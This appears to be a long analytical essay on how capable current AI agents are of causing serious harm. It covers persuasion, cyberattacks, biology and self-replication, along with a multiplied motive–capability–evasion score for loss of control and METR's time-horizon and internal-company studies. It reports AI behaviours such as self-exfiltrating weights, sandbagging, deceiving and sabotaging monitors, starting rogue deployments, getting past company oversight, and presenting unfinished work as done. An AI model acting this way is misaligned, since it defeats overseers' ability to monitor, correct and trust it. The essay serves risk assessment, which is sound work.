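Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, text written by AI can be as effective as text written by people at changing what readers believe. This suggests that the systems available by late 2025 could persuade at least as well as a competent human writer, and later systems could be better. The researchers also found real cases of manipulation with AI, though this was not yet widespread.

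Changing a reader's mind once is much easier than keeping colleagues' trust for years, as Ames did. An agent in a comparable role would have to remember what it had told each person, notice when someone began to doubt it and decide when to keep quiet. Experiments on single messages reveal little about these abilities. But an agent can write to thousands of people at once, and a fraud can succeed even if nearly all of them ignore it.

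#### Cyber operations

AI systems are furthest along in cyber capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The Singapore Consensus reports that newer models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. It singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for a significant increase in cyber capabilities.

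Finding flaws at that rate would take more than one expert. But it is only one stage of an operation like NotPetya, whose makers also had to choose a target, get into its systems, keep their preparations secret and judge when to act. Some developers report that they can no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their tests, meaning that a model might automate a whole operation or find vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. A model that automated a whole operation would replace a small team. These results don't show that a model can do either, though, and a real target has staff who respond. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

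#### Biology

In some tests, AI systems already compare well with specialists. The Singapore Consensus cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

To make a biological weapon, an agent that gives expert answers would need somebody to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and much of the skill for that work comes from practice. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists but failed to make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to tell how much these material barriers still hold people back.

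The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, in which researchers give some people an AI system and compare their performance with that of people who lack it. Some AI companies have used this method to test whether models help people plan biological attacks. Such studies measure the danger more closely than testing the model on exam questions does, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one. But a careful study of laboratory work takes months, and the model may be a generation old by the time the results come out. A small effect would be reassuring about the model and novices studied, but less so about newer models or trained biologists.

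A leading model can match an expert adviser on some tasks, but as an attacker acting alone it falls short of even a novice, because it has no body and cannot walk into a laboratory.

#### Self-replication

An agent that copies itself to another computer has to move its model files, find a machine powerful enough to run them, set up the software and keep paying for the machine. A competent engineer can do each of these things. Bengio and colleagues describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. But in at least one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its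 own code and weights.

Partial success counts for less in replication than in the other areas, since an agent that manages every step except paying for the server has not replicated. The models in these tests were roughly like a junior engineer who needs help at certain points. METR's later finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment suggests that agents have come closer to replicating, but an agent already inside a company can use computers that somebody else has bought and switched on. An agent outside would have to survive while people looked for it, which is harder and resembles the work of a team.

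### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

None of these comparisons shows how the parts combine. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine them into one number. They started from theories of human crime and behaviour in which harm requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control at the same time. They tested 13 leading models on 29 tasks and gave each model three scores between 0 and 1.

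The motive score covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, a preference for AI over humans, and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The capability score covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the evasion score, Huang and colleagues measured situational awareness, deliberate underperformance on tests, deception, persuasion and sabotage of a monitor. They averaged the results within each group and multiplied the three averages:

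loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Suppose that model A scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion. Its overall score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. Model B is much more capable but has half the motive, with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so its overall score is 0.072. Averaging the scores would instead rank B higher, at about 0.50 compared with 0.47 for A. When the scores are multiplied, one low score keeps the overall score low, and a zero makes it zero. The result isn't a probability, so 0.096 does not mean that humans have a 9.6% chance of losing control.

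The averages can hide dangerous strengths. A model with 0.9 for autonomy, 0.9 for hacking and 0 for weapons knowledge would have the same capability score, 0.6, as a model with 0.6 for each, although the first would be far more dangerous on a computer network. When Huang and colleagues apply the score to a particular situation, they avoid this problem by using only the abilities it requires.

To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios and wrote 20 versions of each, for 400 test cases in all. They gave the agents working tools in sealed-off computer environments and had another model, GPT-4.1, monitor them. In one scenario, an agent running short of memory could shut down another agent's work to free memory for its own. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and the monitor missed it.

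Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models. A straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in the first comparison and 32% in the second. The score is therefore considerably better at ranking models by how often they fail than at predicting which scenarios a particular model will fail in.

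Thirteen models are also a small sample. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the higher correlation. Even that assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider below a substantial level. Capability alone did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which the researchers attribute to evasion. Most models were good at recognising that somebody was monitoring them, with an average of 0.71 for situational awareness. Far fewer acted on this, and the averages for sabotage and deliberate underperformance were 0.21 and 0.18.

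The detailed results also support the distinction between knowing and doing. Scores for weapons knowledge ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74, while scores for autonomy and hacking varied much more. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, scored about as well as the larger models on hazardous knowledge but much worse on tasks that required a series of actions.

Planning may affect more than one factor at once. Three of the Qwen models can run with or without an extended reasoning stage before they answer. With reasoning on, they generally became more capable, and their motive scores rose by 18% to 33%. If a change raised a model's motive score by 30% and its capability score by 20%, the product would rise by 56%. Developers therefore can't assume that changing one of the three numbers will leave the others the same.

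Developers can still lower the risk without making a model much less useful. Huang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, extra training that targeted the motives on which it scored highest, and told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at. Together, these measures cut the model's failure rate from 32% to 22%, and the training hardly changed its results on ordinary tests.

### What a simulation cannot show

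No one can check the score against a real case of lost control, because none exists. The 400 cases show that one set of tests predicts another. Some correlation was to be expected, because each scenario combines a motive, an ability and a form of evasion from the same 13 categories that make up the score.

The scenarios are also little evidence of what the models would do unprompted. In one, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of a harmful program that it was supposed to destroy. An agent that obeys shows that it will follow a bad instruction and can conceal what it did, so the scenario is a reasonable test for misuse. Its obedience is much weaker evidence that it would form such an aim by itself.

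Some of the motive tests are doubtful for a different reason. The curiosity score partly measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which most users would consider good behaviour. Sycophancy can do real harm, but it is very different from sabotage. Among the capability tests, the persuasion tests pit one AI agent against another, and an argument that works on a model may not work on a suspicious person.

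The models scored as high as 0.71 on situational awareness, so they may often have recognised the simulation. They may then have behaved better than they would elsewhere, or treated it as a game and behaved worse. The agents also faced unrealistically simple opposition, a single monitor that used a weaker model. An agent that attacked a company would face engineers who change passwords, share what they find and call the police.

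The score also omits opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues divide into the importance of the systems an agent deals with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. Two copies of one model would get the same score even if one answered questions about train times and the other controlled a power grid. The score doesn't measure the size of the harm either. In the simulation, shutting down another agent's work and stealing a company's credentials each count as one failure.

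Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are no substitute for real events and that multiplying the factors leaves out finer interactions between them. Their results are most useful for comparing models and situations, to suggest which need a closer look. The results can't show whether any of these models could match a dangerous person, because no people took the same tests.

### A person can supply the planning

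A person could do the planning that the argument so far has assumed an agent must do itself. Someone with a harmful aim could choose the target, decide when to act, and leave the technical work to an AI system with no aims at all. Together they would have all of Carlsmith's properties. People have already used simpler software in a similar way. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no strategy of its own and relied on years of planning and intelligence gathering by its makers, which most experts believe were the United States and Israel.

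If this is right, serious danger could arrive before agents become good planners. People and current agents also complement each other rather well. A malicious person may know nothing about programming but be good at judging opponents, which METR found to be a weakness of agents.

Suppose a project has five stages, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 10% chance at the fifth, which depends on reading other people's intentions. Its chance of finishing is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If a human partner raises the chance at the fifth stage to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to about 52%. This invented example illustrates how much a partner can add by fixing a single weakness. The same arithmetic applies to a person who could manage everything except one technical step.

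Carlsmith could answer that such a pair confirms his argument, because the person supplies the planning and awareness. That is true, but having a person in that role affects how others can stop the harm. The pair is subject to many human limits, because people sleep, lose their nerve, fear prison and can direct only so many AI systems at a time. The company that runs the model may notice the person's requests and refuse or report them. Laws, police work and access controls can also target the person.

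Some of the human limits do disappear. Accomplices give plots away, and an AI system can do part of their work. In the earlier invented example, someone who replaced four accomplices with software would raise the chance of staying hidden from 77% to 95%, unless the company behind the software reported the plot. An attacker can avoid the company by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The Singapore Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and notes that users can tamper with them and run them without oversight.

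People can also start something they do not intend to manage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that loss of control could follow if someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous agent. That person would supply the motive and start the agent, which would then have to act on its own. How much it could do would depend on how long it could keep a plan going without help.

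## How well do current agents plan and carry out long tasks?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to measure agents by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an agent can complete. An agent's own running time is a poor measure of how well it plans, because it can run for days and achieve nothing. The paper observes that agents often fail to string many actions together even when they have the skills for each step. Longer tasks usually require more actions in sequence, so the time a person would need is a reasonable, if imperfect, proxy for planning ability.

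### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a program can check the solution. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

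METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which in this case falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p(t) equals 0.8, which is h × 4^(−1/b).

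Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 1. The formula gives it a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a four-hour task, 50% for a 16-hour task and 20% for a 64-hour task. If b is smaller, the chance of success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knew which tasks were in the first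 group could rely on the agent for those.

### From minutes to more than 16 hours

The table gives the 50% horizons of some of the leading models of their time. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
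| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | — |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

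The 80% horizons are much shorter. GPT-4's was well under a minute, and Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's at four hours.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the starting year. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher.

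METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks. To estimate accurately the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the agent fails. With few failures, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 hours can fit the results almost equally well, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

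On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities have kept growing exponentially, but models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

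### When would the horizon reach a year?

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. An agent with a horizon that long would match the low end of the preparation time for the deadliest terrorist plots, at least on paper. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings required is:

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂(125) ≈ 7

Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, which is close to the rate since 2023. They take 49 months at seven months each, the rate over the longer period. Counting from May 2026, when METR published its measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon at 50% success would reach a working year in September 2028 or June 2030. At 80% success, starting from Naam's four hours, it would need about nine doublings and reach a working year in May 2029 or August 2031.

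The assumed rate of growth affects the projected dates much more than the uncertainty about the starting point does. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the first date would be about six months later. If it was 66 hours, the upper end, the date would be about eight months earlier. No test yet shows whether the trend will hold for tasks so much longer than those METR has used.

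Making a task ten times longer may not always add the same difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, each doubling did add roughly the same difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

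GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond the top of it. Some of the rapid growth between them was therefore easier to achieve, and a trend line that includes those years may be too steep. However, later models kept improving quickly on the harder stretch. Fithian's result is a good reason to doubt an exact date, but it is weak evidence that progress is about to slow.

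It is also unclear what would count as a 2,000-hour task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. In a true long task, later parts depend on earlier ones, as when fixing one fault in a program reveals another. Much of an employee's work in a year would not qualify as a single long task. Winning the trust of one organisation over a year probably would, but that consists largely of waiting and responding to people, which METR's tasks involve almost none of.

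### Clean tasks and messy work

When METR introduced the time horizon, it listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for sensible value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anybody, rarely has to make a limited resource last, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin uses these differences to attack the measure broadly. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace workers or threaten human survival.

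That conclusion is too sweeping. Human completion times do predict which tasks agents can do, and agents that can do much longer software tasks are more useful to someone attacking software. But Witkin's objection is strong for harm more generally. A spy deals with suspicious colleagues, may have only one chance with each of them, and can lose everything through a single mistake. These are almost exactly the difficulties that METR's tasks lack. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the quality of the whole result than when automatic tests do.

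Recent progress has followed the same division. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have improved models in these fields through reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can easily check millions of attempts, which nobody can do for tasks like choosing a new line of research or negotiating a merger.

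Companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

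Naam finds a large gap between such figures and METR's. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Task lengths predicted from METR's results and a general index of AI ability are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

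Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. The professionals METR hires know as little about a project as a new employee would, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. If the factor of ten is right, agents still fall short of the prediction by a factor of three or four. The better comparison depends on the kind of harm, because someone attacking an unfamiliar company also starts without background knowledge, while an insider like Ames had years of it.

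Naam also argues that the gap is widening because reliable success at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. A rough calculation from the company's figures supports him. If the typical task lies near the middle of each range and METR's formula applies, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's research rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation uses two points for each month, and the 80% values lie well below the shortest tasks in OpenAI's figures, so they are only approximate. They suggest that agents became much more likely to complete hard tasks but remained almost as likely to fail at fairly easy ones.

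### What METR found inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) is the broadest study of how well agents might plan against the people in charge of them. It covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR added test results and eight open-ended challenges of its own, which ranged from hacking its infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

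METR found that agents do best where progress is easy to check. Part of the evidence comes from MirrorCode, a test in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR, agents completed versions of this task that would take people weeks. They also did well at finding software vulnerabilities and making programs run faster.

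Agents were much weaker when they could not improve by trial and error. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers advice organisation, quotes METR's finding that in such cases agents often made "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make". Some harmful projects allow much more trial and error than others. A person can test a malicious program in private until it works, but a fraudster who makes a victim suspicious seldom gets a second try.

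The most direct test of strategic judgement came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI system. He put together 32 plans for getting past the company's oversight, 16 that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which would work. This weakness is notable because choosing between somebody else's plans is presumably easier than inventing a good one. The test was small, though. Random guessing would usually get between 11 and 21 of the 32 right, so a model with slight skill could easily appear to have none. The test also covered only one company's systems, and a model might judge plans better in a field with more public information.

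These weaknesses explain why METR concluded that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. To start a small one, an agent needs only to get hold of some of the computing power its user already has access to, set up other agents to run on it and avoid casual notice. To keep a large one going, it would have to get a long series of decisions right while people looked for it. The companies' safeguards varied in quality, and METR's researcher got past some of them with modest effort. He would have been far easier to catch if the company had also monitored his notes.

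These agents looked less like Ames than like an employee who could start something forbidden but would probably give himself away within weeks. But the assessment dates from before OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the companies have trained stronger models since. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The study of Anthropic it published on 5 November instead examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Over the past year, Anthropic's models had improved roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Human researchers still directed the work, and much of the gain came from their use of models as assistants. This speed-up doesn't require an agent that can run a research programme by itself, so agents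 could still be weak at strategy.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research is a useful test of planning because the agent must choose its own steps, and most ideas fail. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest for volunteers to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of progress by people and by agents. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model that people need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed.

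Each agent started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimated that people would have improved it by about 4% for $10,000. The best agents were better value than people for small budgets, but people were better value for larger ones. The budget at which the two were equally good value, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

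METR says the figure for human costs is very uncertain, and the best agents would look much better if the cost were twice as high. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The agents may have fallen behind because they worked quickly through familiar ideas and soon used them up. The two contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the human advantage may lie partly in deciding what to try next.

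In METR's November assessment, agents had to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's own staff do for a living. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily mark either task, so the results depend on human opinion, and METR's staff may have high standards for work in their own field. But the results fit what OpenAI has found among its researchers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents there still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

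An agent that reports unfinished work as done, whether by mistake or not, is a particular problem for people who want to use it for harm. A company can have an engineer check the work, but a criminal who lacks the skill to do the job may also be unable to tell that the agent has done it badly.

### Running a business

To make money, an agent has to find an opportunity, spend a limited budget and deal with customers who can say no. Many harmful projects require the same things. According to 80,000 Hours, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to earn as much as it could. It earned nothing in four separate runs.

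Four days is a very short time to start a business, and many capable people would also have earned nothing. No people attempted the same task for comparison, so the result can't show that the agent did worse than an ordinary adult would. It does show that an agent with long time horizons on software tasks couldn't readily turn its technical skill into income under those conditions, which matters for the fear that agents could soon pay for their own computers. The Singapore Consensus mentions agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers. These show that an agent can receive income, but a person may have chosen how the agent earns it.

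In a longer experiment, the company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The system ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, a mistake an experienced manager would be very unlikely to make. Its scheduling mistakes also forced the shop to close for three days. These anecdotes come from one shop and don't show how often the system made sensible decisions. The shop did get stock and staff, and a business that makes such mistakes can still affect people.

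### Could judgement catch up?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix these weaknesses, since an agent that could set its own strategy would be worth far more to customers. 80,000 Hours expects agents to become good at setting strategy eventually, but considers it an open question whether scaling up today's training will be enough or developers will need new methods. If judgement improves only through new methods, it could lag behind for years and then improve suddenly, and the trend in agents' performance on software tasks would give little warning.

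Evidence about the newest models is inconclusive. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he also reports that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. According to The Indian Express, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" in its November study of Anthropic.

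## How far does unreliability make an agent less dangerous?

An agent that fails half of its longest tasks may seem unlikely to succeed at a serious crime, because a long plan works only if every essential step does. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a plan with 100 essential steps only 37% of the time, and one with 500 less than 1% of the time. Many of the people who did the most harm prepared for months or years, so an agent with similar aims would have thousands of chances to go wrong.

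The argument holds for plans that a single mistake would ruin and that the planner can try only once. How far unreliability reduces the overall danger depends on how many harmful plans are like that, and on how quickly success rates actually fall as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest mathematical version of the argument comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the idea of a hazard from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If it stays constant, then:

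chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's formula, t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

We would expect a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work, if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

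People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be 25% at three hours and less than 1% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Ord gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25% because he halves the chance at each doubling instead of squaring it, so the gap is larger than he reports. He also points out that the slower decline may simply reflect differences in ability, since the average for a mixed group falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, even if each person's own hazard is constant.

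The model also predicts how long a task can be if the agent has to be more reliable. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

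Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. The gap was similar for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. With a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in each minute of a task, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. That assumption had worked much better for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was predicted to be 19 minutes and measured at 15.

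Errors in the 50% figures are unlikely to explain this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lowering a 12-hour 50% horizon by 20% would reduce the predicted 80% horizon only from 3.9 hours to 3.1.

The curve must therefore be flatter than Ord assumed. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts and succeed more often on very long ones. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his original hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It adds a shape parameter, k:

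chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With these values, on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, an agent would have a 20% chance of success and a person with the same horizon would have a 31% chance, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

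The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Of these, METR uses the log-logistic. Its slope b is set to 0.6 here because that value reproduces the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Chance of completing a 48-hour task | Chance of completing a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 6% | Effectively zero |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 20% | About 1 in 3 million |
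| Log-logistic (b = 0.6) | 1.2 hours | 30% | About 4% |

For a project that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, an agent's estimated chance of success depends almost entirely on which curve is fitted to the data. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. METR has no tasks anywhere near that long, so its data can't show which curve is right at that length. Even though errors multiply over a long plan, we therefore can't tell whether such an agent would occasionally complete one that takes a year.

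The shape of the curve also affects how long unreliability will last. If horizons keep doubling every four months, agents with a constant hazard would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about two years after reaching 50%. With the log-logistic curve in the table, this would take more than three and a half years. The delay matters a lot to a company that wants to sell dependable agents, but less for harm, because few attackers need to succeed 99 times out of 100.

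### Do agents settle down, or do tasks differ?

Ord's newer interpretation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But the same flat curve can appear when the agent's chance of failing in each hour stays constant throughout every task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 40 hours on half of all tasks and two hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be 59% on four-hour tasks, 47% on eight-hour tasks and 38% on 16-hour tasks. If it had the same half-life on every task, its success rate would be squared each time the task length doubled, giving 59%, 35% and 12%. The average falls more slowly because the agent still completes most of the 16-hour tasks that suit it, though it fails nearly all the others.

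Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kind METR fits can show that the hazard falls within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If tasks of equal length differ greatly, an agent that succeeds once at a task will probably succeed again, but if they are all alike, the first result doesn't help predict the second. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

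Zhao used this agreement to estimate the hazard within a task and found no clear evidence that it fell for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the hazard appeared to rise, as it would if errors built up. In the newer data, this rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for tasks on which METR had actually timed people. The method also relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, such as that METR did not rerun harder tasks more often. The results are best read as a reason to doubt that the hazard falls as an agent works through a task, and as only weak evidence that it rises.

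A more trivial cause of the gap may be odd failures on very short tasks. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noticed that Grok 4, an earlier model with a similar gap, had such failures on tasks as short as two seconds. A few of these would lower the 80% horizon but would be weak evidence about long plans.

The explanation affects how dangerous an agent could be. If agents became less likely to fail as they worked, an agent that had got through the early stages of a harmful project would be increasingly likely to finish it. If the explanation is instead that tasks differ, an agent could be quite dependable on long projects of one type and nearly useless on others of the same length.

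### Three experiments on longer tasks

Three papers from 2026 tested more directly how success falls as tasks get longer. Their results differ on the shape of the decline, and none of the papers tested the strongest models of the time.

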